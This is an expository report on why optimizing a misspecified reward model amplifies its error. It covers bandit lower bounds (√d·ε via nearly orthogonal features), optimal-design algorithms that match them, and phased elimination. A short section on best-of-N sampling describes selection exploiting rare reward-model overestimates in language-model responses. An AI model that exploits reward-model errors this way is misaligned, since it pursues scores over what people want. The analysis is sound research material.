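# Why optimization amplifies reward misspecification: lower bounds from bandits and offline reinforcement learning, and what they imply for learning from preferences

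## Regret, approximation error, and what it means to amplify an error

In bandits and reinforcement learning, a learner chooses actions to collect reward, usually relying on a model of the reward fitted to data. The model is misspecified when none of the functions it can represent equals the true reward. This is usually the case. A linear model of a reward that is only roughly linear is misspecified, and so, very probably, is the reward model that scores a language model's responses in place of a human judge. A line of theorems that began in 2019 shows that once the learner optimizes, the reward it loses can exceed the model's error by a factor that grows with the number of features in the model, or with the mismatch between the data and the actions the learner ends up taking.

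This line of work began with *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* by Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), which found that features describing the value of every action to within a small uniform error are not enough for learning from a reasonable number of trials. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, then studied the question in the bandit problem, where the definitions are easiest to state because there is a single decision and no sequence of states.

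### Actions, features and regret

A bandit problem has k actions, and action a has a mean reward r(a) that the learner does not know. In each round the learner picks one action and observes a reward for that action only, usually with noise. Without further information, it would have to try all k actions. Features make a large k manageable. The learner knows in advance a vector φ(a) of d numbers for each action, with d typically much smaller than k, and models the reward as θ·φ(a), a weighted sum of the features with unknown weights θ. The reward class is the set of functions the learner can represent, here all linear functions of the d features. If r is in the reward class, the problem is realizable, and without noise, trying d actions with linearly independent feature vectors is enough to determine θ and therefore every reward.

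Regret is the true reward of the best action minus that of the action chosen. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (Maran and Szepesvári, 2026) distinguishes simple regret, the loss from one final choice, from cumulative regret, the sum of a learner's losses over n rounds. A choice that loses 0.1 each time loses 100 over a thousand rounds, so a persistent error makes cumulative regret grow in proportion to n.

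A learner can get data online or offline. An online learner chooses each query based on the answers to earlier ones. An offline learner receives a fixed dataset of actions and rewards and cannot collect more. This difference matters here because an online learner can try an action that its model may be overrating.

The misspecification error ε is the distance from the true reward to the nearest function in the reward class, where distance means the largest gap at any action:

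ε = min over θ of max over a of |r(a) − θ·φ(a)|.

A function that attains this minimum is a best approximant. The measure is strict, because a model that is perfect at a million actions and off by 0.3 at one more has an error of 0.3. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) uses the same worst-case measure for contextual bandits, in which rewards also depend on a context that the learner observes before it acts.

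### Which error survives infinite data

Two quite different errors separate a fitted reward function from the truth. Estimation error comes from noise and from the finite number of observations, and it shrinks as observations accumulate. Misspecification error has nothing to do with sample size. Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári (2023), in *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation*, write the relation as an oracle inequality:

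error of the fitted function ≤ α × (error of the best function in the class) + statistical error.

The inequality concerns estimates of long-run values rather than bandit rewards, but its form is general. As the dataset grows, the statistical error goes to zero but the product remains. With unlimited data, the learner would know the exact mean reward of every action in the dataset, but it would still have to return a linear function, and no linear function passes through all of those means. The multiplier α may be 1 or very large. The corresponding quantity for decisions is the amplification factor, which is the regret that remains after estimation error has vanished, divided by ε.

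The same separation appears in Maran and Szepesvári's bound for kernel ridge regression, which fits functions from a much richer class than the linear one. They bound the error at a given action by the sum of a noise term, a term for the complexity of the function that approximates the target, and ε times a multiplier. As n grows, the first two terms vanish, leaving only the ε term in the guarantee.

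If a bandit learner has infinite data on each of the k actions, misspecification does it no harm, because it can ignore the features, average the rewards for each action and choose the action with the highest average. The features and their errors matter when k is far larger than the number of trials the learner can run, or when the dataset leaves some actions out.

### The benchmark of 2ε

Suppose that the learner already holds a function f with |f(a) − r(a)| ≤ ε at every action, and that it picks the action c that maximizes f. Let b be the action that is truly best. Then

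r(b) ≤ f(b) + ε ≤ f(c) + ε,

f(c) + ε ≤ r(c) + 2ε.

The outer steps use the accuracy of f at b and c, and the middle step uses the fact that c maximizes f. The regret r(b) − r(c) is therefore at most 2ε. This bound doesn't depend on d or k, and f need not be linear. Van Roy and Dong (2019) use the same argument in an appendix to *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, and Lattimore and colleagues state it in terms of queries: any number of queries that is enough to estimate every reward to within δ is also enough to find an action within 2δ of the best.

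Three actions with one feature each show the bound at work. The numbers are invented for the purpose.

| Action | Feature | True reward | f = 0.5 × feature | f minus true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.70 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| C | 1.3 | 0.55 | 0.65 | +0.10 |

The weight 0.5 is the best available, since a smaller weight increases the error at B and a larger weight increases the error at C. Hence ε = 0.10. Maximizing f selects C, and the regret is 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15, below the limit of 0.20. The regret can come closer to the limit. If C instead has the feature 1.22 and the true reward 0.51, f rates C at 0.61 and B at 0.60, ε is still 0.10, and the regret is 0.19. A regret this large requires f to underrate the best action and overrate the selected one, each by almost ε.

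Maximizing an imperfect function ordinarily gives regret of up to twice the approximation error. The interesting cases are those in which no constant multiple of that error bounds the regret.

### Two ways to lose more than 2ε

The two-line proof assumed that the learner knows f. The theorems of Du and colleagues and of Lattimore and colleagues assume only that such an f exists in the reward class. A learner can know that the class contains a good function and still be unable to identify it from its queries or data.

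A second invented example has three actions with single features 0.1, 1 and −1 and true rewards 0, 1 and −1. The weight 1 predicts rewards of 0.1, 1 and −1, which are within 0.1 of the truth for every action, and maximizing these predictions selects the best action. Now suppose the dataset contains only the action with feature 0.1, repeated often enough to determine its mean reward, 0, exactly. Least squares returns the weight 0, which fits the data perfectly but predicts the same reward for all three actions, so maximizing the prediction can select the worst action, with a regret of 2. The error grows through extrapolation, because the predictions from weights 0 and 1 differ by only 0.1 at feature 0.1 but by 1 at feature 1.

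An online learner would fix this immediately by trying the other two actions. But when the number of actions is exponential in d, it cannot try them all, and for some sets of features the actions it tries give almost no information about the rest. This leads to the lower bound of order √d·ε.

Regret can also exceed the benchmark because the learner's reward function is accurate only on average, as is usual with a learned reward model. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) study a language model that draws N candidate responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score under a reward model. They measure the reward model's quality by its mean squared error over responses from the reference policy, which generates the candidates.

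Such an average can be small while some individual errors are large. As an illustration, suppose the reference policy produces a certain kind of bad response 1% of the time, with a true reward of 0 but a reward-model score of 1. Suppose the model scores all other responses correctly, and none above 0.9. The root-mean-square error is √(0.01 × 1²) = 0.1. A single random response is bad once in a hundred prompts. The highest-scoring of ten independent samples is bad about one time in ten, and the highest-scoring of 500 is bad more than 99 times in a hundred. Each bad choice loses 0.9 in true reward if a response worth 0.9 was available. In general, if the data contain action a with probability p(a), the mean squared error is at least p(a) times the squared error at a, so the error at a can be as large as the root-mean-square error divided by √p(a). The average therefore only weakly limits the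 error on rare actions, and maximization favours whichever rare action has the largest overestimate. The 2ε argument is still valid in this example, but ε must be the worst-case error, which is 1.

Ordinary least squares can produce both difficulties at once. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) constructs a class of two functions, one close to the truth everywhere and the other exact on most of the data but badly wrong on a small region. For illustration, suppose the good function is off by 0.1 everywhere, for a mean squared error of 0.01, and the bad one is off by 0.49 on 4% of the data and exact on the rest, for a mean squared error of about 0.0096. Because the bad function has the lower mean squared error, more data makes least squares more likely to select it. If the learner's decisions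 then depend on the 4%, it faces an error of 0.49 even though the class contained a function with an error of 0.1. How large this amplification can be depends on how much more often the decisions visit the region than the data do, which is a question of coverage.

### Why supervised learning escapes

None of this troubles ordinary prediction, with the same features and the same ε. Lattimore and colleagues make the comparison directly. Draw n actions from some distribution, observe their rewards, fit θ by least squares, and test the fit on a fresh action from the same distribution. Under reasonable conditions on the features, the expected squared error is with high probability of order

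d/n + ε².

The dimension d multiplies 1/n but not ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.01, a million samples bring d/n down to ε² = 0.0001, and with more samples the root-mean-square error levels off on the order of 0.01. A regret of √d·ε would be 0.1, ten times as much.

*On the stability and accuracy of least squares approximations* (Cohen, Davenport and Leviatan, 2011) bounds the expected squared error of a least-squares fit to noisy observations, with predictions clipped at a known bound on the target. The error bound has three parts: the smallest mean squared error that any function in the class achieves, times a factor that tends to 1 as n grows; a noise term 8σ²d/n, where σ² is the largest noise variance; and a remainder that also vanishes with n. The theorem requires n to be large enough, relative to d and to the shape of the features, for the fit to be stable. As n grows, the bound tends to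 the smallest mean squared error in the class, which is at most ε² because a mean squared error cannot exceed the square of the largest error. Least squares therefore does not amplify misspecification when its error is averaged over the training distribution.

Decision-making changes the distribution on which errors count. A supervised learner is judged by its average error on actions like those it has seen, whereas a learner that acts is judged by its error at the one action it selects, and it selects that action for its high estimate. Du and colleagues state that their lower bounds do not come from any failure of supervised learning, because their assumptions allow efficient fitting whenever the data distribution is fixed. They interpret the difficulty as the agent not knowing which distribution to fit on. The useful distribution would put its weight on the actions worth choosing, but those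 are the actions the learner is trying to find.

Maran and Szepesvári point out that a richer model can therefore perform worse even with infinite data. Extra features reduce ε but may raise the factor multiplying it. If that factor is √d, going from 100 to 400 features doubles it, so the extra features help only if ε falls by more than half.

### What "unavoidable" means

Amortila and colleagues show that least squares can amplify an error, but the same paper gives another regression procedure that avoids this failure. Proving that amplification is unavoidable therefore requires a lower bound, which is a claim that for every algorithm there is some instance on which it does badly. That instance can depend on the algorithm. No single instance is hard for every algorithm, because an algorithm with that instance's best action written into its code can choose it without making a query.

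Lattimore and colleagues use this order in their definition of query complexity. An algorithm, which may be randomized, qualifies if it returns an action with regret below δ for every reward vector within ε of a linear one. Its worst case is the largest expected number of queries it makes on any of these reward vectors, and the query complexity is the smallest worst case among qualifying algorithms. In the bound that Van Roy and Dong state, the features can also be chosen to exploit the algorithm's weaknesses, so a particular set of features may still be harmless. For instance, if every feature vector is zero, all rewards lie within ε of zero, and any action has regret at most 2ε.

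A lower bound also needs a stated limit on what the learner may observe. With k noise-free queries, a bandit learner knows every reward, so the bounds for online learners apply only to smaller budgets. For an offline learner, the limit is on the kind of data. Huang and colleagues fix the mean squared error of the reward model and how well the reference policy covers good responses. They show that for any algorithm, however much computation it uses, there is some true reward and reward model within those limits for which its regret is at least a certain amount.

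The example with features 0.1, 1 and −1 gives a complete lower bound of this sort. The true rewards there are 0, 1 and −1. Suppose a second problem has rewards 0, −1 and 1, which the weight −1 fits to within 0.1. A dataset containing only the action with feature 0.1 is identical in the two problems, so any algorithm behaves the same way in both. If it picks the action with feature 1, its regrets are 0 and 2; with feature −1, they are 2 and 0; with feature 0.1, they are 1 and 1. The average over the two problems is always 1, even if the algorithm randomizes. Every algorithm therefore has regret of at least 1, or at least ten times ε, on one of the two problems. More copies of the same data would not help, but one query to either of the other actions would.

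## The hidden-action construction behind the √d lower bound

In the last example, the learner would have avoided failure with one more query. Any single query becomes almost useless when one rewarding action is hidden among a great many worthless ones and the features do not narrow the search. An earlier theorem about linear bandits contains part of this idea.

### One changed reward

Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *Misspecified Linear Bandits*, studied how algorithms designed for linear rewards perform when the rewards are not linear. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) credits them with the first study of this question for a fixed set of actions. When the rewards are linear, the best algorithms keep cumulative regret over n rounds to the order of d√n, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of actions. Ghosh and colleagues prove that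 any algorithm with this guarantee on every linear problem has regret proportional to n on some problem that differs from a linear one in the reward of a single action.

The proof starts from a linear problem with 1 + c√n actions, for a constant c, in which one action is far better than the others, which are nearly equal. Under the guarantee, the algorithm can play inferior actions at most about αd√n times, for some constant α. Since there are c√n inferior actions, at least one of them gets no more than αd/c plays on average, a number that does not grow with n. The proof then raises that action's reward until it is the best. The algorithm can detect the change only by playing the action, which it rarely does. So, with a probability that does not shrink as n grows, it still plays the originally best action in all but about 3αd√n of the n rounds, even though that action now earns less reward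 than the new best one.

This result constrains only algorithms that fully exploit linearity. UCB, a standard algorithm that ignores features and keeps a separate optimistic estimate for each action, has regret of order √(kn) up to logarithms. When k is about c√n, this is of order n^(3/4), which is less than linear. The theorem also does not show amplification. The altered action's reward has to rise from well below that of the previously best action to above it, so the change is larger than the regret from each later play of the previously best action.

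Ghosh and colleagues also propose a compromise, an algorithm that tests whether the rewards of d actions predict the reward of another action. If they do, it runs a linear algorithm, and if they don't, it runs UCB. This works when most actions deviate from the linear model, but the test will usually miss a single deviating action among many. On ranking data from Yahoo, which they grouped into 500 actions with 50 features, a linear regression had an average residual of 0.15 and a largest residual of 0.67, compared with an average reward of 1.13. The linear algorithm had high regret on this data, and the combined algorithm switched to UCB when its test had enough samples.

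### Finding the one action that pays

Du and colleagues used a problem in which ignoring the features also fails. Their hard sequential problems all contain the same bandit problem, which Van Roy and Dong later presented separately. One of k actions has reward 1 and the other k − 1 have reward 0. Rewards are noiseless, so a single query to the action with reward 1 identifies it.

Lattimore and colleagues show that, without features, a learner that must always return the paying action needs (k+1)/2 queries in expectation. A learner can achieve this by querying the k actions in random order until one pays. The paying action is equally likely to be at each position in the order, so the average is (1 + 2 + … + k)/k = (k+1)/2.

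To see that no algorithm does better, suppose the rewarded action is chosen uniformly at random from the k actions. An algorithm's average over these k problems cannot exceed its worst case, so a lower bound on the average is enough. Every query returns 0 until the algorithm finds the rewarded action, so a deterministic algorithm tries the actions in an order fixed in advance. The rewarded action is equally likely to be at each position in that order, which gives the same average of (k+1)/2. A randomized algorithm is a mixture of deterministic ones, so its average cannot be lower.

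A learner that has seen k − 1 zeros can identify the last action as the rewarded one without querying it. This saves 1/k of a query on average. The published lemma does not account for this saving, but the difference does not affect what follows. Allowing occasional failure does not help much either. Du and colleagues prove that an algorithm that finds the rewarded action with probability 0.9 still needs at least 0.9k queries in the worst case.

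### Nearly orthogonal feature vectors

Each of the k actions has a d-dimensional feature vector. If d = k, each action can have its own coordinate, and a linear function can represent any rewards. If d is smaller than k, the vectors cannot all be orthogonal, because d dimensions hold only d mutually perpendicular directions. But they can all be nearly orthogonal, even when k is exponentially larger than d.

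This is a consequence of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a result about placing points in fewer dimensions while nearly preserving the distances between them. In the form used here, if

d ≥ 8 log(k)/η²,

then there are k vectors of length 1 in d dimensions such that the inner product of any two lies between −η and η. The logarithm is natural.

Du and colleagues prove it by drawing the vectors at random. If we rotate the axes so that one of two independent random unit vectors points along the first axis, their inner product is the first coordinate of the other. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1 and have equal means, so the first coordinate has mean square 1/d and a typical size of 1/√d. The chance that its square exceeds β/d is at most e^(−β/4) when β is at least 6. Setting β = 8 log k makes this chance at most 1/k² for each pair. There are fewer than k²/2 pairs, so with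 probability above one half, every pair's inner product has absolute value at most √(8 log(k)/d), which is at most η.

For a million actions in 1,000 dimensions, the typical inner product is about 0.03, and the lemma guarantees that all 500 billion pairs stay below 0.34. In 11,000 dimensions, the guarantee tightens to about 0.1. The √d in the lower bound comes from this geometry.

### Why the features do not shorten the search

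Let action i have reward 1 and every other action have reward 0, and choose the weights θ = φ(i), the feature vector of action i. The prediction at action i is φ(i)·φ(i) = 1, which equals the true reward. At any other action a, the prediction φ(i)·φ(a) is within η of the true reward. The true reward function is therefore within η of a linear one.

The same feature vectors work for every choice of rewarding action, so they carry no information about which action it is, and the learner faces the same search as it would without them. This gives Proposition 3.2 of Lattimore and colleagues. For every ε > 0 and every d ≥ 8 log(k)/ε², with d ≤ k, there are features such that any learner guaranteed to find an action with regret below 1 needs at least (k+1)/2 queries in expectation on some reward function within ε of linear. A learner that knew the weights φ(i) could pick the rewarding action immediately.

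In the realizable case, where rewards are exactly linear with weights φ(i), a query to action a would return φ(i)·φ(a), which is small but generally not zero. It takes d suitable queries to solve such a problem, so with 1,000 features, 1,000 queries would be enough even for a million actions. In the hidden-action problem, an error of up to ε lets the true rewards deviate from linear by just enough to turn all these small numbers into zeros. Each wrong query then rules out only the action queried, and finding the hidden action among a million takes about 500,000 queries on average.

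Shrinking the weights to φ(i)/(1+η) strengthens the result slightly, though the published proof does not need this change. The prediction at the rewarded action falls to 1/(1+η), and the largest error over all actions falls from η to η/(1+η). A regret of 1 is therefore at least 1 + 1/η times the misspecification error. If all actions have identical features, η is 1 and the multiple is 2, which is the 2ε benchmark of the previous section. For three vectors at 120° to one another in a plane, η is 1/2 and the multiple is 3. The multiple grows as the vectors get closer to orthogonal.

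### The cost of a small tolerance

The hidden reward need not be 1. Suppose that it is δ and that the learner must find an action with regret below δ, which again means finding the hidden one. With weights δφ(i), the predictions at the other actions are within δη of zero, so the construction stays within misspecification error ε as long as η ≤ ε/δ. A smaller δ permits larger inner products and hence more vectors in the same number of dimensions. Solving the lemma's condition for the largest possible k gives Corollary 3.3 of Lattimore and colleagues. For every δ > ε there are features for which the expected number of queries, on some reward function within ε of linear, is at least

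½ · exp( (d−1)/8 · (ε/δ)² ).

With d = 1,000 the formula gives these values:

| Tolerance δ | Actions in the construction | Lower bound on expected queries |
|---|---|---|
| 2ε | 3.6 × 10¹³ | 1.8 × 10¹³ |
| 3ε | 1.1 million | 530,000 |
| 4ε | 2,450 | 1,200 |
| 5ε | 148 | 74 |
| 10ε | 3 | below 2 |

Doubling the tolerance from 2ε to 4ε lowers the bound by ten orders of magnitude, because the exponent depends on δ squared. Even with exactly linear rewards, finding an action hidden among 1,000 orthogonal feature vectors takes about 500 queries, because there are 1,000 unknown weights. A bound below 2 therefore does not mean that two queries are enough. The last two rows of the table are below 500, so at those tolerances the corollary does not show that misspecification requires more queries than learning in 1,000 dimensions already does.

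The range of tolerances that require many queries widens as the number of features grows. At d = 10,000, the bound for δ = 10ε is about 134,000 queries. The exponent depends on d and δ only through (d−1)/δ², so quadrupling d roughly doubles the tolerance at which the bound requires a given number of queries.

### Regret over many rounds

A learner that acts for n rounds loses δ in every round until it first plays the hidden action. Theorem F.1 of Lattimore and colleagues turns this into a bound on cumulative regret. It fixes the number of actions k and makes the hidden reward as large as ε allows:

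δ = ε · √((d−1)/(8 log k)).

The printed proof omits the factor ε from this definition. Without it, the linear predictions at the worthless actions could be off by as much as 1, and the rewards would not lie within ε of the reward class. *Parallelizing Contextual Bandits* (2021) restates the theorem with the factor included.

The theorem as printed gives regret of at least δ · min(n, (k−1)/2). This needs a correction too, though only to a constant. Suppose that n is less than k and that the learner never repeats an action. It has missed the hidden action throughout its first t rounds with probability 1 − t/k. Summing over the rounds gives an expected n − n(n+1)/(2k) rounds without the hidden action. At n = (k−1)/2 this is about three quarters of n, not all of it. The expected number is never less than half of min(n, k−1), however, which gives the safe version

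regret over n rounds ≥ ½ · ε · min(n, k−1) · √((d−1)/(8 log k)).

*Parallelizing Contextual Bandits* has ¼ instead of ½. Reward noise does not weaken the bound, because observations of worthless actions have the same distribution wherever the reward is hidden.

With a million actions, the square-root factor is about 3 at d = 1,000 and about 10 at d = 11,000. For at least one placement of the hidden action, a learner that plays 100,000 rounds misses it in at least 95% of them on average. The learner then loses about 2.9ε per round when d = 1,000 and 9.5ε when d = 11,000. A learner that holds the best approximant might already lose 2ε per round, so with a million actions this form of the bound is much larger than that only when d is in the thousands.

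These factors are small partly because of the constant 8. Du and colleagues quote a sharper tail bound for random unit vectors, under which the chance that the squared coordinate exceeds β/d is at most exp((1 + log β − β)/2). For a million actions, β = 59 is then enough, compared with 8 log k ≈ 110.5 in the lemma. This raises the factors to about 4.1 and 13.7, a calculation that neither paper carries out.

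Calling the result a √d lower bound leaves out a tradeoff between the size of the loss and the number of rounds for which it lasts. If k grows exponentially with d, log k grows in proportion to d, so the square-root factor stays constant and the loss is a fixed multiple of ε over exponentially many rounds. If k is only polynomial in d, the loss grows almost like √d·ε, but the bound covers only polynomially many rounds. With k = d², for instance, the factor is about √(d/(16 log d)), and the bound applies to budgets below d² rounds.

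*Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues, 2020) extends the bound to problems with several decision steps. Its lower bound contains, for each step, a term proportional to √d times the number of rounds times an error measure, which in one-step problems is the misspecification error of the reward. The error enters to the first power, as in Theorem F.1. This term comes from including a sequence of misspecified linear bandits and applying the result of Du and colleagues. The theorem's statement does not show the logarithm of the number of actions that divides the factor in Theorem F.1.

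### When the bound applies

The bound does not apply to every large bandit problem with an imperfect linear model. In the Yahoo data, with 500 actions and 50 features, the factor √((d−1)/(8 log k)) is just under 1, so Theorem F.1 adds nothing to the 2ε benchmark. The high regret on those data was a failure of the linear algorithm, and UCB avoided it.

The budget also has to be small compared with k. *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023) adapts the construction to problems in which the best action beats every other by at least Δ, and shows how the bound changes with the number of rounds n. If ε is at least 3Δ·√(8 log(k)/(d−1)), regret grows in proportion to nΔ while n is at most of order k. For larger n, the learner has had time to try every action, so misspecification no longer forces a loss in every round. The lower bound for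 algorithms with sublinear regret is then of order k·log(n)/Δ, which ordinary bandit algorithms that don't use features attain.

The features must also be uninformative, and Van Roy and Dong make this the centre of their interpretation. With a hidden reward of 1, the condition for the construction is

ε√d ≥ √(8 log k).

For a million actions, the right-hand side is about 10.5. Features accurate to within ε = 0.1 satisfy the condition once d reaches 11,053. At that dimension, randomly generated features can approximate the rewards to within a tenth of the best reward, whichever action has it, so a small ε is no evidence that the features help find that action. Van Roy and Dong interpret the condition as describing how fast the error falls as one adds features unrelated to the rewards.

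With 100 features and the same error of 0.1, ε√d is only 1, and the lemma does not supply such features for even two actions. Van Roy and Dong's rule of thumb is that features that are few in number and still accurate must be informative. They also prove a guarantee for this side of the picture: at a tolerance of ¼, a learner can find a good enough action efficiently whenever ε√d ≤ 1/100. (Their lower-bound theorem gives the number of trials on the other side as of order 2^d. The lemma behind it supports only exp(ε²d/8), in agreement with Corollary 3.3 at δ = 1.)

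*Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) finds a similar threshold for individual problems with noisy rewards. Once the misspecification that the learner must allow for exceeds a certain level, the lower bound on the number of samples equals the bound for a problem without features. That level depends on the problem but is at most the difference between the highest and lowest rewards.

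Du and colleagues are more pessimistic. They conclude that the difficulty is not pathological and may arise in practice, because random vectors suffice and so almost all feature maps make the hidden-action problem hard. But their argument fixes the rewards, with a single rewarded action, and varies only the features. Features in use are seldom random, since people design or train them to predict something related to reward. Their stronger argument is that the last layer of a modern neural network is often very wide, which makes a large ε√d plausible even when ε is small. Neither paper tests whether such a layer distinguishes the very best actions any better than random features would.

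For a million actions, Van Roy and Dong's two conditions leave a wide gap between ε√d = 0.01 and about 10.5. The upper end rises slowly with the number of actions, while the lower end does not depend on it. Van Roy and Dong expect efficient learning to extend into the gap, because 0.01 is stricter than their argument requires. How far depends on how well the learner chooses the actions it queries.

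## The matching guarantee and the algorithms that reach it

A learner that chooses its own queries can place them where errors in the reward have little effect on the fitted weights. In the earlier example with features 0.1, 1 and −1, an error of 0.1 shifts the fitted weight by 1 if it occurs at feature 0.1, but by only 0.1 if it occurs at feature 1. Lattimore and colleagues use this idea to prove that, for every set of features, a learner can find an action with regret of order √d·ε using a number of queries that is nearly proportional to d and does not depend on the number of actions. This regret matches the lower bound from the hidden-action construction up to constants and logarithms.

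### Optimal experimental design

Optimal experimental design is the branch of statistics that studies where to take measurements. A design ρ gives each action a share ρ(a) of the measurements, and the shares add up to 1. The d × d matrix

G = Σ ρ(a) φ(a)φ(a)ᵀ

records how well the measured actions cover each direction in feature space. For any action b, measured or not, let

s(b) = φ(b)ᵀ G⁻¹ φ(b).

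When the measurements are noisy, the variance of the least-squares prediction at b is proportional to s(b), so a good design keeps the largest s(b) small. In one dimension, G is the average squared feature. Measuring only at feature 0.1 gives G = 0.01 and s = 100 at features 1 and −1, while measuring only at feature 1 lowers the largest s to 1.

No design can bring the largest s(b) below d, because the average of s over the design's own measurements is the trace of G⁻¹G, which is d. Some design attains this limit if the features span all d dimensions (the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, 1960). Such a design also maximizes the determinant of G, and at least one uses no more than d(d+1)/2 actions. The feature vectors of these actions lie on the surface of the smallest ellipsoid, centred at the origin, that contains every feature vector.

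With 1,000 features, d(d+1)/2 is 500,500. If the learner accepts a maximum s(b) of 2d instead of d, it needs far fewer actions, at most 4d·log log d + 16, or about 7,750. Lattimore and colleagues take this bound from a textbook by Michael Todd, which also gives an algorithm that finds the design in roughly kd² computing steps. The algorithm reads the features of all k actions, but the learner queries only the actions in the design.

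### Where √d enters

Let θ be the weights of a best approximant and write r(a) = θ·φ(a) + Δ(a), so that |Δ(a)| ≤ ε for every action. The learner queries each action in the design once, without noise, and computes the weighted least-squares solution

θ̂ = G⁻¹ Σ ρ(a) r(a) φ(a).

When we substitute for r(a), the linear part gives back θ exactly, because the sum of ρ(a)φ(a)φ(a)ᵀ is G and cancels G⁻¹. Only the deviations from linearity are left:

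θ̂ − θ = G⁻¹ Σ ρ(a) Δ(a) φ(a).

Multiplying by φ(b) gives the resulting shift in the prediction at action b:

φ(b)·(θ̂ − θ) = Σ ρ(a) Δ(a) c(a), with c(a) = φ(b)ᵀ G⁻¹ φ(a).

The coefficient c(a) is how much the reward at a influences the prediction at b. Proposition 4.5 of Lattimore and colleagues uses four steps to bound the size of the shift.

| The shift is at most | Reason |
|---|---|
| ε · Σ ρ(a)\|c(a)\| | No deviation exceeds ε |
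| ε · √(Σ ρ(a)c(a)²) | An average is at most the root mean square |
| ε · √s(b) | The sum of ρ(a)φ(a)φ(a)ᵀ is G, so the sum under the root equals s(b) |
| ε · √(2d) | The design keeps s(b) at or below 2d |

The dimension appears only in the last line. The first three lines hold for any queries from which least squares can determine θ̂, but s(b) can be arbitrarily large if the queries are badly placed. In the one-dimensional example, s = 100, so the shift can be as large as 10ε = 1, which is the extrapolation error found there.

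An example constructed for this report shows how the full factor arises. Suppose there are d actions, the unit vectors along the coordinate axes, and a further action b whose coordinates are all 1/√d. Dividing the queries equally among the axes is an optimal design, with s = d at every action. If each reward on the axes is ε higher than the best linear prediction, every fitted weight is too high by ε, and the prediction at b is too high by d · ε/√d = √d·ε. With 100 features, that is ten times ε. If the deviations had random signs, they would mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of about ε at b. The learner could also query b, but an action set may contain all 2^d vectors with coordinates ±1/√d, and one of these matches the signs of the deviations, whatever they are.

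The true reward at b may differ from θ·φ(b) by another ε, so the fitted function is within ε(1 + √(2d)) of the truth at every action. By the argument behind the 2ε benchmark, the action with the highest prediction has regret of at most

2ε(1 + √(2d)).

This is Proposition 4.2 of the paper, which states it with a strict inequality. If each measured reward also has an error of up to β, the accuracy becomes ε + (ε + β)√(2d), so measurement errors are amplified by the same factor.

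For d = 1,000, the guarantee is about 91ε after 7,750 queries, whether there are a million actions or a trillion. Corollary 3.3 shows that no general guarantee below about 3.6ε is possible with the same number of queries. Both bounds grow like √d, but the first is about 25 times larger. Querying every action in an exact Kiefer–Wolfowitz design would improve the guarantee only to 65ε and could take up to 500,500 queries.

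The result also narrows the gap in Van Roy and Dong's comparison, where efficient learning at a tolerance of ¼ was guaranteed only for ε√d up to 0.01. For small ε, solving 2ε(1 + √(2d)) < ¼ raises that limit to about 0.088, which is still far below the values at which the hidden-action construction applies. Some feature sets permit a smaller factor than √d, but a guarantee that covers every feature set cannot assume this.

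### Phased elimination

With noisy rewards and a loss in every round, the learner has to stop querying poor actions as soon as it can recognize them. Phased elimination, which Lattimore and colleagues adapt from the realizable case, does this in phases of increasing length. It keeps a list of active actions, which at first contains all k. In each phase it computes a near-optimal design for the active actions, plays each action a about m·ρ(a) times, and fits θ̂ by least squares. It then removes every action whose predicted reward falls short of the highest prediction by more than

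2 · √((4d/m) · log(kn)),

doubles m and starts the next phase.

During a phase, the error of a prediction relative to the best approximant is, with high probability, at most 2ε√d plus half of this threshold. The half-threshold covers noise and shrinks as m grows, but the 2ε√d term does not shrink. Because the threshold does not include this term, the algorithm may remove the best action, but it then keeps some action whose mean reward is within 2ε(1 + 2√d) of the removed action's. A loss of this size can occur in each phase, and the number of phases is of order log n.

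If the highest and lowest mean rewards differ by at most 1, the expected regret over n rounds is at most a constant times

√(dn·log(nk)) + εn√d·log n.

The first term comes from estimation error and the second from misspecification, which adds ε√d·log n per round. The algorithm does not need ε as an input. If ε is known, adding a multiple of ε√d to the threshold keeps the best action with high probability, which removes the log n from the second term. For very large or infinite action sets, a different argument replaces the first term with d√(n·log n), which does not depend on the number of actions.

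Setting the two terms equal gives the point at which misspecification becomes the larger cost:

n = log(nk) / (ε·log n)².

The √d cancels, so the crossover depends on ε and only weakly on the number of actions. With a million actions and ε = 0.001, it comes after about 177,000 rounds. If d = 100, each term is then about 0.12 per round, ignoring the constant in front. After a million rounds, the estimation term is about 53,000 and the misspecification term about 138,000. For a learner that knows ε and uses the wider threshold, the crossover comes after about 31 million rounds.

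With ε = 0.01, the formula gives a crossover at about 3,300 rounds. When d = 100, each term at the crossover is about 0.8 per round. Rewards differ by at most 1, so the bound is uninformative there, and more rounds do not help because ε√d·log n keeps growing.

### A second route through the eluder dimension

Van Roy and Dong obtain a similar guarantee from the eluder dimension, which Daniel Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013. For a given class of reward functions, it measures how long a learner can keep trying actions whose rewards it could not have predicted from earlier ones. An action is independent of the earlier ones, at a given tolerance, if two functions in the class differ on it by more than the tolerance even though the root of their summed squared differences on the earlier actions is within the tolerance. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence for which, at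 the given tolerance or some larger one, every action is independent of those before it. For linear functions of d bounded features, it is of order d times a logarithm.

Their algorithm keeps every weight vector of length at most 1 whose summed squared error on the t queries so far is at most ε²t. The best approximant always qualifies, since its error on each query is at most ε. To use up these surprises, the algorithm queries the action on which the remaining weight vectors disagree most. When the largest disagreement is small, any of these vectors predicts every reward well.

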